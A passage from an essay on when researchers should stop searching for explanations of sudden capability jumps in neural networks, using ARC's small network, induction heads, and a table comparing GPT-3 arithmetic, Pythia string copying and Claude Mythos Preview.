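Researchers who stop too early may rely on an explanation that is wrong or incomplete. One of ARC's small networks is a good example. It has 432 parameters and a hidden layer of 16 neurons, and it reads ten numbers and gives the position of the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers found that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and that several others compute the largest number with one of the inputs left out. This is a sensible way to do the task, and a network the researchers built by hand to use the same idea throughout reached 99%.

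The researchers concluded that their explanation was still incomplete, though many people would have stopped at that point. They had worked out only 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 had much denser connections. They couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the network they had built by hand. The hand-built network shows that the method can solve the task, but not that the trained network relies on it. Most importantly, they couldn't use their account to calculate an accuracy close to 95.3%. They regard finishing the explanation as a formidable research challenge.

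Their account was incomplete rather than false, which is a milder failure than being refuted. Induction heads are another cautionary case, since later work credited a different set of heads with learning from worked examples. Two cases are too few to show how often convincing explanations fail. They do show that researchers should require a number or a prediction before accepting an explanation, since a plausible story about a few neurons is fairly easy to find.

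Stopping too late mainly wastes effort. Matolcsi describes an automatic search for explanations of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but doesn't connect the two facts. A search that rewards deeper explanations might end up rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which plays no part in the model's behaviour. It could use far more computation than the training did and never find the facts that matter for safety. Researchers who look for ever deeper causes of a jump can make the same mistake if they forget which contrast question they set out to answer.

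Researchers who stop too early can resume the search if someone has kept the checkpoints, random seeds and training data order, but they can't recover the time and money spent on a search that lasted too long. This favours stopping fairly early when the records are safe and little depends on the answer. It makes sense to search for longer if a company is about to delete its checkpoints, or if a wrong explanation could lead people to trust a dangerous model.

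Researchers can also decide in advance what would count as failure. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks that if its approach doesn't work, ARC has a significant chance of finding this out within 6 to 12 months. A deadline like this makes it harder to continue a search out of habit, though it doesn't show that an explanation is impossible.

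### Applying the tests to three jumps

| Test | GPT-3's arithmetic | String copying in Pythia models | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Mostly passed: accuracy per digit rises smoothly | Not passed: the probability of the right token also jumps | Not passed: tests outside the index show gains too |
| Manipulation | Rescoring removes the jump, but nobody has isolated a cause inside the models | Passed: later attention patterns give the earlier model the ability | No public experiment |
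| Spread | Unknown: one published run per size | Passed for differences in timing between seeds, with only ten runs per size | Unknown: no published repeat of the training |
| Compression | A short formula accounts for the shape of the jump | A short account of the ability, but none of the exact step | Outsiders lack the data to try |
| Decision | Probably passed | Passed for most forecasters, but not for researchers who study training | Not passed |

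For GPT-3's arithmetic, the measurement test justifies ending only the search for a sudden event. None of the tests, except perhaps the decision test, gives a reason to stop asking why accuracy per digit rises so steeply with model size. If researchers stop asking, the reason is that few people now need the answer.

The copying task in the Pythia models comes closest to being fully explained. Baherwani and colleagues produced the ability in an earlier checkpoint by changing only attention patterns, so the search for why that checkpoint failed and the next one succeeded can stop there. Variation across seeds provisionally accounts for why one run learned the task earlier than another, though someone may still find a feature of the starting weights that predicts the timing. The heads that mattered on different prompts also overlapped only weakly, which is a reason to repeat the manipulation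 test on new prompts before treating the explanation as settled.

The search for the cause of Mythos Preview's jump should continue, because the explanation could affect whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Outsiders can't run most of the tests, because Anthropic holds the checkpoints, the training records and the unreleased scores. They have had to stop before finding the cause, and thinking more about the public data is unlikely to help much. Anthropic could make progress by training smaller models with and without each of its new methods, and by continuing training several times from one checkpoint to estimate how much the results vary. It could let an outside group check the results without publishing the methods.
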